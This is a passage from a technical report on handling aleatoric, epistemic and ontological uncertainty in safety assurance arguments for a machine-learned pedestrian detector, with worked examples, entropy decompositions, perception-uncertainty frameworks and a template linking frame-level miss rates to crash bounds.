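They recommend prevention first, because it makes further measures unnecessary. They also claim that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, since developers can build only limited knowledge into a system, and that removal during use is better suited to it. They do not test the claim about tolerance, and just before making it they call tolerance necessary for coping with unforeseen scenarios.

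Both statements can be partly right. A thermal camera might pick up the body heat of somebody in a carnival costume, even if no engineer thought of costumes. But the engineers could not have said beforehand that costumes were covered. Even if SMIRK's first network correctly recognises the person in the costume, the second may reject the image as too unlike the training data, in which case the car will not brake.

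Removal during use has worked, at least on a small scale. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, studied a vehicle detector based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Experts had drawn up a model of what causes the detector to miss vehicles, including rain and reflections. After using statistical tests to look for causes missing from the model, Adee added traffic density. The disadvantage of learning from cars in use is that an accident may be the first sign of a missing condition.

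Forecasting is the hardest of the four to apply to ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee suggest arguing at release that this uncertainty is low enough, but they give no way to measure it. Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up, but only by making assumptions of their own.

### Turning the three kinds into entries

It would be convenient if the kind of uncertainty determined what engineers should write in the record of deficits. The argument would go like this:

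1. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs in the risk estimate, so it needs no entry.
2. Epistemic uncertainty yields a deficit that more data or a better model can close.
3. Ontological uncertainty yields at most a general entry, which states that something may be missing.

The first premise is right about the estimate, because if 5% of pedestrians are invisible to the camera, they count towards the miss rate. The problem is calling that 5% irreducible.

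Suppose the camera sees a dark shape behind a hedge, and in 30% of such images the shape is a person. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the true answer Y for a given input x. If Y is 1 for a person and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now the engineers add a radar reading z. In a quarter of the cases the echo is strong, and 90% of those shapes are people. In the rest it is weak, and 10% are people. The law of total variance, which Gruber and colleagues apply to missing inputs of this sort, splits the 0.21 in two:

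Var(Y|x) = average of Var(Y|x,z) + variance of the average answer across radar readings = 0.09 + 0.12

For engineers with only a camera, all the uncertainty was irreducible. Adding radar removes the 0.12, which is more than half of it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about experiments in general. It defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment can reduce, so the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the available equipment.

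None of this affects the claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, but it matters if the argument also claims that the miss rate is as low as reasonably possible. Calling the uncertainty "irreducible" is then a claim about the choice of sensors, which a reviewer can dispute. SMIRK's car already has a radar, but the network that recognises pedestrians does not use it.

The risk estimate may also contain the wrong amount of randomness. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the probability of failure is

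Φ(−(50 − 20) ÷ √(10² + 4²)) = 0.002673

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This looks like pure aleatoric uncertainty, but the means and standard deviations come from limited data. If the standard deviation of strength is really 12, the same formula gives almost 0.009, more than three times as much. More data would improve the engineers' estimate of the variation, but the variation itself would stay, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) also explains. A noise level that somebody has estimated is therefore a possible deficit, even when the noise itself belongs in the risk estimate.

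### Epistemic uncertainty that more data will not close

The second premise works for a test that is too small. For other deficits it can mislead, and a formula that Gruber and colleagues take from statistics helps to explain why. When a model predicts a number, its expected squared error for a given input has three parts:

expected squared error = Var(Y|x) + variance of the prediction + bias²

The first part is aleatoric, and the other two are epistemic. The second measures how much the prediction would change if the engineers trained the model on a different sample, and it usually shrinks as the sample grows. The third is systematic error, which can stay the same however much data they collect. Calculating the parts requires the true relationship between inputs and answers, which nobody knows for real roads. Whether engineers can measure the split in a neural network is a separate dispute.

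Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that systematic error from choosing the wrong type of model essentially disappears with very flexible models such as deep neural networks, if other assumptions about the data hold. Gruber and colleagues object that these assumptions often fail. A flexible network can fit almost any pattern in its data, but the data may lack important inputs or contain errors.

Missing data can make a network learn the wrong probability without anyone noticing. Suppose 30% of one type of dim image contain a pedestrian. Annotators skip images they find too difficult, so they label only half of those with a pedestrian but 90% of those without. The labelled images make up 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 78% of the total, and the share of them with a pedestrian is 0.15 ÷ 0.78, or about 19%. A network trained on them learns 19% instead of 30%. Training on ten times as many images labelled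 in the same way would only bring its estimate closer to 19%.

Measurement error can increase Var(Y|x). A scratched lens, for example, blurs the image and makes people and posts harder to tell apart. The increase is aleatoric by definition, although a new lens would remove it. Wrong labels can also bias a model in ways that a larger sample does not correct.

Gruber and colleagues conclude that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too simple for so many sources. Their objection is stronger against the division's usefulness than against its completeness. They define epistemic uncertainty as everything that is not aleatoric, so the division covers the skipped images. But they call this definition vague and of limited value, and for a record of deficits they are right. An engineer who reads "epistemic" cannot tell whether to collect more photographs, collect different ones or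 find out what the annotators threw away.

They recommend looking at how people produced the data. Survey statisticians have long done this using the total survey error framework, tracing a data set from its design to final use and asking what could go wrong at each step. The answers are easier to link to an assurance argument. For example, skipped images weaken the claim that the labelled data represent the operational design domain.

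### Unknown to whom?

The third premise is true of a condition no one has thought of. Only the earlier entry on the completeness of the domain description covers it, and that entry has no known bound. Fauriat (2026) points out in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that something outside the model does not widen the error bars, because the calculation never included it.

But ontological uncertainty also depends on the model, and a detector's model differs from its engineers' models. Suppose the training and test photographs contain nobody in a wheelchair. The detector has learned nothing about wheelchairs, but any engineer who looks through the photographs can notice the gap and write a specific entry for it. Here is that entry next to one for camera noise, again assuming that the detector missed 5% of the pedestrians in its test.

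| | Camera noise | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of uncertainty | Aleatoric, but with an estimated noise level | Ontological for the detector, epistemic for the engineers |
| Assertion weakened | The inference from the test photographs to the road | The same inference |
| What is not known | How noisy the cameras become after years of use | How many wheelchair users the detector misses |
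| How far the claim could be wrong | The engineers can add the highest plausible noise to the photographs and repeat the test | If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector misses them all, the miss rate rises from 5% to about 6% |
| What would reduce the gap | Measurements from used cameras | Photographs of wheelchair users, for training and testing |

Both deficits are assessable, including the one that began as ontological. Even in the worst case for the wheelchair entry, the 7% limit would still be met. But the car would then never brake for anyone in a wheelchair, so the engineers would need a separate limit for this group.

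## Whether the aleatoric–epistemic split can be measured in deep networks

An engineer can look through the training photographs and notice that wheelchair users are missing, but this is slow and depends on who looks. Alternatively, the software could attach two numbers to every answer, one for ambiguity in the image (aleatoric uncertainty) and one for gaps in what the network has learned (epistemic uncertainty). If the second number stayed low, the engineers could cite it as evidence that they had collected enough data. Researchers have had ways to calculate such numbers for about a decade, but they disagree about whether the numbers actually measure these two kinds of uncertainty.

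### Splitting entropy in two

The usual calculation needs several networks, or several versions of one network, that answer the same question. Suppose each looks at a patch of the camera image and gives a probability p that it contains a pedestrian. Entropy measures how undecided that answer is. For a yes-or-no question, in bits, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, examine the standard way to split it:

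entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the answers + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. Mutual information is how much that total would fall, on average, if we learned which network was right. In practice, it measures how much the networks disagree.

The argument for calling the first of the two terms on the right "aleatoric" is that if the engineers knew which network was right, any doubt left in its answer would have to come from the image. Since they don't know, they average the doubt over all the networks. The second term is called "epistemic" because, on this argument, the rest of the doubt comes from not knowing which network to believe.

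Here is the calculation for two networks.

| Probabilities of "pedestrian" | Total | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Disagreement ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row could come from two excellent networks trained on thousands of dark shapes like this one, half of which were people. It could also come from two untrained networks that output 0.5 for every image. The untrained networks have learned nothing, but their epistemic score is zero, and no calculation using only the numbers in that row can distinguish the two pairs.

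### Where the different answers come from

The formula works on any spread of answers, so a lot depends on how engineers produce the spread. Three methods are common.

A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Training each network takes a lot of computation, so an ensemble typically has only five to ten members. The method assumes that the networks will agree where the data determine the answer and differ where they don't. But *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) points out that, because all the members learn from the same photographs, the spread of their predictions reflects chance in the training procedure and leaves out how the networks would have differed if the engineers had happened to collect other photographs.

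Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. The software runs the same image through it many times, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time. The method assumes that the thinned-out networks resemble the range of networks consistent with the training data. Engineers choose the share of units to switch off, so their choice partly determines how widely the outputs spread.

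An evidential network produces the spread in a single pass by outputting a distribution over possible probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this distribution works like two counts of evidence. Counts of 90 for "pedestrian" and 10 against give an average probability of 0.9, as do counts of 9 and 1, but the smaller counts leave that probability much less certain. The method assumes that a network can learn suitable counts from ordinary labels. This is a strong assumption, because a label records what is in a picture but not how sure a network should be about it.

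Evidential networks have drawn especially sharp criticism. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen and Wornell, 2024) builds on earlier findings that the epistemic score may not vanish even with infinite data. It concludes that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that when they do well on practical tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) finds that the scores are relative rather than absolute. An image that scores 0.2 may deserve more suspicion than one that scores 0.1, but neither score means much on its own.

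### Disagreement and ignorance

The problem with the untrained networks also arises when predictions are not all 0.5. Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner that knows nothing and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although one would expect all of the learner's uncertainty to be epistemic.

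The highest possible epistemic score, 1 bit, goes to a learner that has narrowed p down to exactly 0 or exactly 1. This learner has established that the outcome is certain but not which outcome it is, so it has more information than the first learner. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what "epistemic" ought to mean. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) uses the same kind of two-option case to show that established definitions conflict. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but almost zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. A third school defines it by how well the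 training data support the prediction. In a safety case, "low epistemic uncertainty" could therefore mean several different things unless the term is defined.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the two words for too many quantities: how unsure a model is, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how accurate the model is, and how noisy the data are. The entropy terms are at best estimates of some of these quantities, and the estimates can be far off when there is little data.

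Wimmer and colleagues also tested the aleatoric and epistemic scores on real networks. They trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets ranging from 1% to 100% of two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They repeated the test with the Laplace approximation, which estimates a spread of weights around one trained network. Epistemic scores generally fell as the data grew, as they should. But in three of the four combinations of method and collection, the aleatoric score also started high and fell, even though collecting more pictures does not make any one picture clearer.

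In another test, they shrank the images in steps. At a tenth of the original width and height, the images were only about three pixels by three. Accuracy fell sharply and the aleatoric scores rose, but the ensembles' epistemic scores stayed very low. Finally, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods. The Laplace approximation put nearly all of the increase in the epistemic term, while the ensemble divided it between the epistemic and aleatoric terms.

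### Two scores that rise and fall together

If the two scores measure different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh looked for such images in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and on the smaller CIFAR-10, which has ten. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of answers that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

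Each of the twelve methods gave every test image an aleatoric score and an epistemic score, and the images were ranked by each score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had a correlation of at least 0.93.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous kinds of picture are also rarer in the ImageNet training data. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related formula to estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two scores with a correlation of only 0.15, neither of which used the entropy split. One came from an ordinary network and the other from a method that measures how far an image lies from the training data.

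*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating a high correlation between the two estimates as a failure, because the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties may be correlated too. The researchers could check this on CIFAR-10 because about fifty people had labelled each of its 10,000 test images, and the spread of those labels served as a reference for the true probabilities. They then took the true epistemic uncertainty to be the network's regret, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor.

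On CIFAR-10, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87. The networks made most of their avoidable errors on pictures that people found ambiguous. An estimated correlation of 0.93 seems much less alarming when compared with 0.87, although the two papers used different networks. The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way.

The objection removes one argument against the split but doesn't show that the split works. Paplhám and colleagues therefore tested fourteen methods on two data sets where the true risk and the regret clearly rank images differently, so two separate scores should help. They measured how far each method fell short of the best possible choice of which images to reject. For the median method, using both scores instead of the better one reduced this shortfall by only 4% on one data set and 9% on the other.

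### When every network agrees

For an assurance argument, epistemic scores that are too low are more worrying than scores that are too high. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where the score falls to almost zero while the ignorance it is meant to measure stays the same.

This abstract construction can be applied to the pedestrian detector. Suppose the engineers took all their photographs in summer. In winter, a hooded shape appears beside the road. Either 90% of such shapes are people, or only 10% are people and the other 90% are shrubs wrapped against the frost. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the summer photographs do not help to decide between them.

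In an ensemble that represented this correctly, half the members would give 0.9 and half 0.1, and the epistemic score would be 0.53 bits, as in the first row of the table. In a simulation with these probabilities, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement was about 0.33 bits early in training and about 0.0005 bits after long training. Good training had led every member to give 0.5, the best single answer under this uncertainty, which is the case in the last row of the table.

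This collapse applies when training determines the best hedged answer, as it can for networks trained on many simulated versions of a problem. An ordinary detector learns from one set of photographs, which may not settle its answer to the winter question. Young analyses a simplified version of that situation, using linear models with more parameters than data points. The members do disagree there, but how much depends on the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance of the predictions without changing what the engineers know.

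In the winter example, as with the images that annotators skipped, more of the same data would not help, but a few labelled winter photographs probably would. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce, but a single score does not separate the two.

A larger network can also lower the epistemic score. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained networks of different widths to read handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, mutual information fell while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble, averaging out its internal differences before they reach the output. Replacing a detector with a wider one could therefore lower its epistemic score even if the team added no photographs to the training data.

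The members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble to fit a curve that had rapid wiggles and almost no noise at one end, and gentle slopes and a lot of noise at the other. Regularization, which discourages overly complicated fits, led all the members to miss the wiggles in much the same way. Because they agreed, the epistemic score stayed low there. Their errors looked like noise, so the aleatoric score rose. An engineer reading those scores would attribute the errors to noise in the data, although a better model would have fixed them.

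### The case for the scores

Kirsch nevertheless defends mutual information as a measure, arguing that it captures how much learning more about the model could reduce uncertainty in its predictions. The best-established use of mutual information is active learning, where engineers have many unlabelled images but can label only some of them.

The table shows why it might help. The first and last rows both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but a label for the first patch would count against one of the two networks, while a label for the last would favour neither. In experiments reported by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing images by mutual information led to better models than choosing them by total entropy.

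Mutual information's success in active learning is a little puzzling, because total entropy was often the better estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information works because it is closer to a measure of how much the model will learn from the next label, and active learning proceeds a few labels at a time. If so, a score that is good for choosing which photographs to label can still be a poor estimate of how much the model has left to learn.

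The other main use is to detect unfamiliar inputs, and ensembles have a good record at this. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods to outline structures in lung scans, throat tumour scans and retinal photographs. In theory, the epistemic score should be better for detecting altered scans or images from another camera, and the aleatoric score for predicting where doctors disagree. This held for most combinations and tasks.

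An ensemble of five ordinary networks stood out, doing very well on every task. How well the other methods spotted unfamiliar images depended on which aleatoric method they were paired with, which suggests that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were still mixed.

As Kirsch's digit-reading networks widened, their epistemic scores shrank, but the networks became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. The unfamiliar clothing images still scored higher than the familiar digits. Engineers can therefore use the ranking, but they have to set any alarm threshold again whenever they change the network.

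A method's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. Paplhám and colleagues ranked their fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 by how well each identified avoidable error, then by how well each detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for somewhat unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. Chance in training does not explain these low correlations, since repeating the avoidable-error ranking with new networks gave a correlation of 0.93. A carmaker that chose a method because it was good at flagging snow would therefore have little evidence that it also flags avoidable errors.

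### Other ways to represent ignorance

Some researchers want to replace the single average probability. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues for outputs such as probability intervals and credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. A network that has seen thousands of dark shapes, half of them people, could then output 0.5, while an untrained one could output the whole interval from 0 to 1. The paper reports that four models of this type were better than several Bayesian and ensemble methods at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

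This addresses what a network can express, but engineers still need a training method that produces wide intervals in the right places. Taking the lowest and highest answers of an ensemble would not be enough, because two untrained networks that both output 0.5 would give an interval of zero width.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead start from the decision, defining uncertainty as the loss a model expects from its best action. Suppose that failing to brake for a person incurs a loss of 10 and braking for nothing incurs a loss of 1. If the model's probability that a person is present is 0.5, the car should brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the probability is 0.1, the car should still brake, but the expected loss is 0.9 because it will probably be braking for nothing. The second case is more uncertain by this measure, although the first has higher entropy.

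Like entropy, this measure depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds a bias term for the difference between those probabilities and an external reference. This term could reveal the error that the curve-fitting ensemble hid, but calculating it requires the reference, which for a detector means labelled photographs.

### What a low score supports

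Disagreement between networks is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If one network gives 0.9 and another gives 0.1 for the same patch, at least one is wrong. But two networks that both give 0.9 may both be right or may have learned the same mistake from the same photographs.

A low score from an ensemble supports one narrow claim, that retraining the detector from a different random start would probably not change its answer to this image. It can support a second claim if the engineers test that claim. Suppose they run five networks on the 2,000 test pedestrians, 100 of whom the detector missed, and sort the results by disagreement.

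| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | 1,900 | 60 | 3.2% |
| High disagreement | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The score is informative, and a car that slowed down whenever the networks disagreed would be safer. But 60 of the 100 misses happened while the networks agreed. The engineers need the test set's labels to calculate that the miss rate is about 3% when disagreement is low. Without the labels, they would know only that the networks agreed on 95% of the pedestrians.

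Neither claim shows that the training data are sufficient. If an engineer cites low disagreement as evidence that they are, the record of deficits needs an entry like this one.

| | Agreement between networks as evidence about the training data |
|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The asserted solution that links the disagreement report to the claim "The training photographs cover the operational design domain" |
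| What is not known | How often all five networks agree on a wrong answer in conditions that the training photographs lack |
| How far the claim could be wrong | No known bound; the 3.2% covers only conditions that appear in the test photographs |
| What would reduce the gap | Labelled photographs from other seasons, places and groups of people; more photographs of the same kind would not help |

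This deficit is recordable but not assessable, although the engineers can make parts of it assessable by naming particular conditions. If they photographed 300 different people in hooded winter coats and the detector missed none, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of people dressed that way, provided the 300 were a fair sample. That test does not need an ensemble, but disagreement between networks might help the engineers choose which conditions to photograph first.

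## Perceptual uncertainty and the points where it enters

Labelled photographs can show that five networks agree on a wrong answer, but not why. The cause may be fog, a misaligned camera, a careless annotator or a vague definition of "pedestrian". In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) sorted such causes by where they enter perception, the process that turns a road scene into a description the car can act on.

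### Uncertainty instead of accuracy

In machine learning, accuracy usually means a score on a test set. Czarnecki and Salay prefer to speak of uncertainty, a concept they borrow from measurement science. Someone who measures a length can't check the result against the true length, which is unknown. The standard reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, therefore treats accuracy as a qualitative concept. People can instead estimate the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity. They can correct for an instrument that always reads too high, but they remain uncertain whether the correction is adequate.

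Perceptual uncertainty is a car's limited knowledge of the true state of the world after sensing and interpretation. Test scores help engineers estimate it, as does information about how good and how representative the test set is. The acceptable level depends on what the car is uncertain about. It is higher for a slightly rough road surface, which affects only comfort, than for a large pothole, which affects safety.

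The comparison with measurement works better for numerical outputs than for categories. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out that the *Guide* covers quantities. It could in principle apply to a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian, but it doesn't address one that decides whether something is a pedestrian. For categories, they propose giving each possible answer a probability. They list five sources of uncertainty: the training data, ambiguous inputs, the choice of model, its parameters and errors in new inputs. Vague category definitions aren't a separate item on their list, but they come first on Czarnecki and Salay's.

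### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle. Its corners are real-world situations, sensor data and a concept such as "pedestrian", and its sides link them:

- Semantics links the concept to situations by settling who counts. Their example defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle.
- The sensory channel turns a situation into data, such as a camera image or a radar return.
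- Interpretation turns the data into a description that uses the concept, such as "pedestrian, standing still".

A car has to get from the situation to the concept through the data. The semantics side links the situation directly to the correct concept, but the car has no access to it.

A learned component needs two of these triangles, one for development and one for operation. During development, people collect example situations, record them, label the recordings and train a network. The network learns "pedestrian" only from these labelled examples, which don't capture the word's full meaning. In operation, the network interprets new recordings.

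### Seven factors

Czarnecki and Salay place seven factors on the two triangles. The examples in this table apply them to the pedestrian detector.

| Factor | Example of what is uncertain | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | Whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian | Coverage and labelling |
| Coverage of situations | Whether the photographs include enough people in long coats | Model uncertainty |
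| Situation uncertainty | What stands half hidden behind a hedge | Labelling and the detector's output |
| Sensor properties | What a distant child looks like at the camera's resolution | Labelling and the detector's output |
| Labelling uncertainty | Whether annotators marked every pedestrian | Model uncertainty |
| Model uncertainty | What the network has learned to look for | The detector's output |
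| Operational domain uncertainty | Whether the roads and cameras in use match those in development | The detector's output |

Czarnecki and Salay state most of these links directly. The link from labelling to the model follows from their remark that model uncertainty depends on the training data.

A small gap in the definition of a pedestrian can affect several later steps. If the definition doesn't mention people pushing bicycles, photographers may not look for them, and annotators may disagree about whether to label them as pedestrians. The network then learns from too few examples with inconsistent labels. Adding a sentence to the definition would help with both problems, but only if it were done before the photography and labelling.

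Czarnecki and Salay suggest ways to gauge each factor. Disagreements between annotators can reveal a vague concept, and extra labels for lighting or clothing let engineers count how many photographs show each condition. Distance and the share of a person that is hidden can be used to measure situation uncertainty. For the operational domain, software can count how often new images look unlike the training data. Finding situations that nobody has thought of is harder and takes extensive testing and data collection on real roads.

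### Three layers and a pedestrian in fog

Kläs and Vollmer proposed a simpler scheme in 2018, with three layers like those of an onion. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes them:

- Model fit is the uncertainty inherent in the model, which engineers estimate from its errors.
- Data quality adds the uncertainty that comes from poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images.
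- Scope compliance concerns whether the model is being used where it was meant to be used. A network tested on German traffic signs is out of scope on American roads.

If the detector misses a pedestrian in fog, how the two schemes classify the miss depends on what the operational design domain allows and what the photographs show.

| Circumstances | Czarnecki and Salay | Kläs and Vollmer |
|---|---|---|
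| The domain allows fog, and the training and test photographs include some | Situation uncertainty and sensor properties, perhaps also coverage | Data quality |
| The domain allows fog, but no photograph shows it | Coverage, model uncertainty and operational domain uncertainty | Unclear |
| The domain excludes fog, but the car drove anyway | Operational domain uncertainty | Scope compliance |

The schemes agree best in the last row, but in the first they can lead engineers to different remedies. Kläs attributes to data quality any error in a test situation beyond what model fit explains. If the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in clear weather and 12% in fog, the extra nine percentage points are attributed to data quality. Suppose adding foggy photographs to the training set reduces the miss rate in fog to 7%. Five of the nine points then came from poor coverage, although the name "data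 quality" suggests a problem with the image. The other four may come from the fog itself, the camera or coverage that is still too thin.

The middle row is unclear because Kläs describes scope both as what engineers trained and validated the model for and as what they intended it for. Fog is outside the first scope but inside the second, so an engineer using the second description would conclude that the car was in scope and that the test data were unrepresentative.

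The layers are easier to measure because engineers can calculate the nine points from a test set with weather labels. They also suit software that estimates uncertainty while the car is driving, such as the uncertainty wrappers that Kläs and others later developed. The seven factors are harder to separate, but engineers can learn more from them about what to fix.

### From factors to assertions

Neither scheme was designed around the parts of an assurance argument. The table below connects the seven factors to the small argument for the detector, in which test photographs support a claim about the road. That argument needs two more context elements, a definition of "pedestrian" and a description of the camera.

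| Factor | Context | Evidence | Inference from the photographs to the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | The definition of "pedestrian" is clear and suitable | The test labels follow it | |
| Coverage of situations | | | The test photographs sample the whole domain |
| Situation uncertainty | The domain description states how distant or hidden a pedestrian may be | | The photographs have the same mix of distances and hiding places as the road |
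| Sensor properties | The camera description is correct | | The test camera represents the cameras in the cars |
| Labelling uncertainty | | The test report counts misses correctly | |
| Model uncertainty | | The network's own scores are reliable, if the argument cites them | The network behaves on other images as it did on the test images |
| Operational domain uncertainty | The domain description fits the roads where the cars drive | | The photographs still represent those roads |

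Five of the seven factors affect more than one assertion, so a factor's name alone is not specific enough to enter in the record of deficits. "Sensor properties" could mean that someone wrote down the wrong camera model or that cameras drift out of alignment after a year on the road. Correcting the document would fix only the first problem.

Coverage appears in one column but also needs care, because Czarnecki and Salay use the term for both training and test data. A detector trained without foggy photographs may perform worse in fog, but a good test will reveal this. If the test set has no foggy photographs, the detector may still work well in fog, but nobody knows whether it does, so only this second gap weakens this argument.

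### Counting one weakness twice

Suppose the operational domain allows fog, about 2% of pedestrians appear in fog, and neither the training nor the test photographs include any fog. The detector missed 5% of pedestrians in its test. A review then finds that no photographs are labelled as foggy, that the models in an ensemble give conflicting results for some foggy trial images, and that a novelty detector flags the same images as unfamiliar. All three findings come from the missing fog photographs, although they look like separate problems of coverage, model uncertainty and operational domain uncertainty.

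If the detector missed everyone in fog, its overall miss rate would be

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 100% = 6.9%

This is just within the 7% limit. An engineer who allowed 1.9 percentage points separately for each finding would get 10.7% and reject the detector unnecessarily.

Double counting can also make an argument look too strong. The networks and the novelty detector all learned from the same photographs, so they may miss the same problems. Low disagreement among the networks and few novelty alarms therefore may not be independent reasons for confidence.

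It helps to make one entry for each cause and list every assertion or finding that it affects.

| | Pedestrians in fog |
|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The inference from the test photographs to the road; the entry covers all three findings |
| What is not known | The miss rate in fog |
| How far the claim could be wrong | The overall rate could be 6.9% instead of 5%, if 2% of pedestrians appear in fog |
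| What would reduce the gap | Test photographs taken in fog, and weather records to check the 2% |

Merging can also go too far. Fog and a badly focused camera may both blur images and set off the same alarm, but photographs of fog wouldn't help correct the camera's focus. Two findings belong in one entry if the same new information would settle both.

### From missed frames to crashes

A miss rate still says little about crashes. Czarnecki and Salay left the structure of the argument to later work, and three years later their group proposed one. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call it the Integration Safety Case for Perception. It is a template that connects a claim about the whole car to tests of one perception component. The steps are:

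1. Start with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by the component's errors.
2. Divide that limit among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in it. Reserve part of the limit for patterns that nobody has listed.
3. For each pattern, multiply three probabilities: that the situation occurs, that the errors occur in that situation, and that a crash follows.
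4. Split the error probability by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and weight each condition by how common it is.
5. Express each sequence of errors in terms of errors in single frames, which engineers can measure.

A separate claim is that each pattern includes every dangerous sequence of errors in its situation. The steps are deductive, so the limit at the top follows if the claims at the bottom hold. All the uncertain generalisations from data are at the bottom.

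In the case study, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A network detects vehicles from lidar data at ten frames a second. Tracking software continues to track a detected car until the network has missed it nine times in a row. Five more frames without braking would be enough to cause a crash, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses in a row during an approach of at most 55 frames.

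| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the network missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, using the upper limit | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the shares gives at most 0.01% per stopped car. Salay and colleagues assumed that there is one stopped car every 500 metres and that 14 misses always cause a crash. Their final figure is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which at ten frames a second allows one crash every 5,000 km.

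Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, even though the network missed a smaller share of cars in them. The 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same 4.5% of misses, the total bound would fall roughly ninefold without any change to the network. Someone keeping a record of deficits can use this to decide which test to run next.

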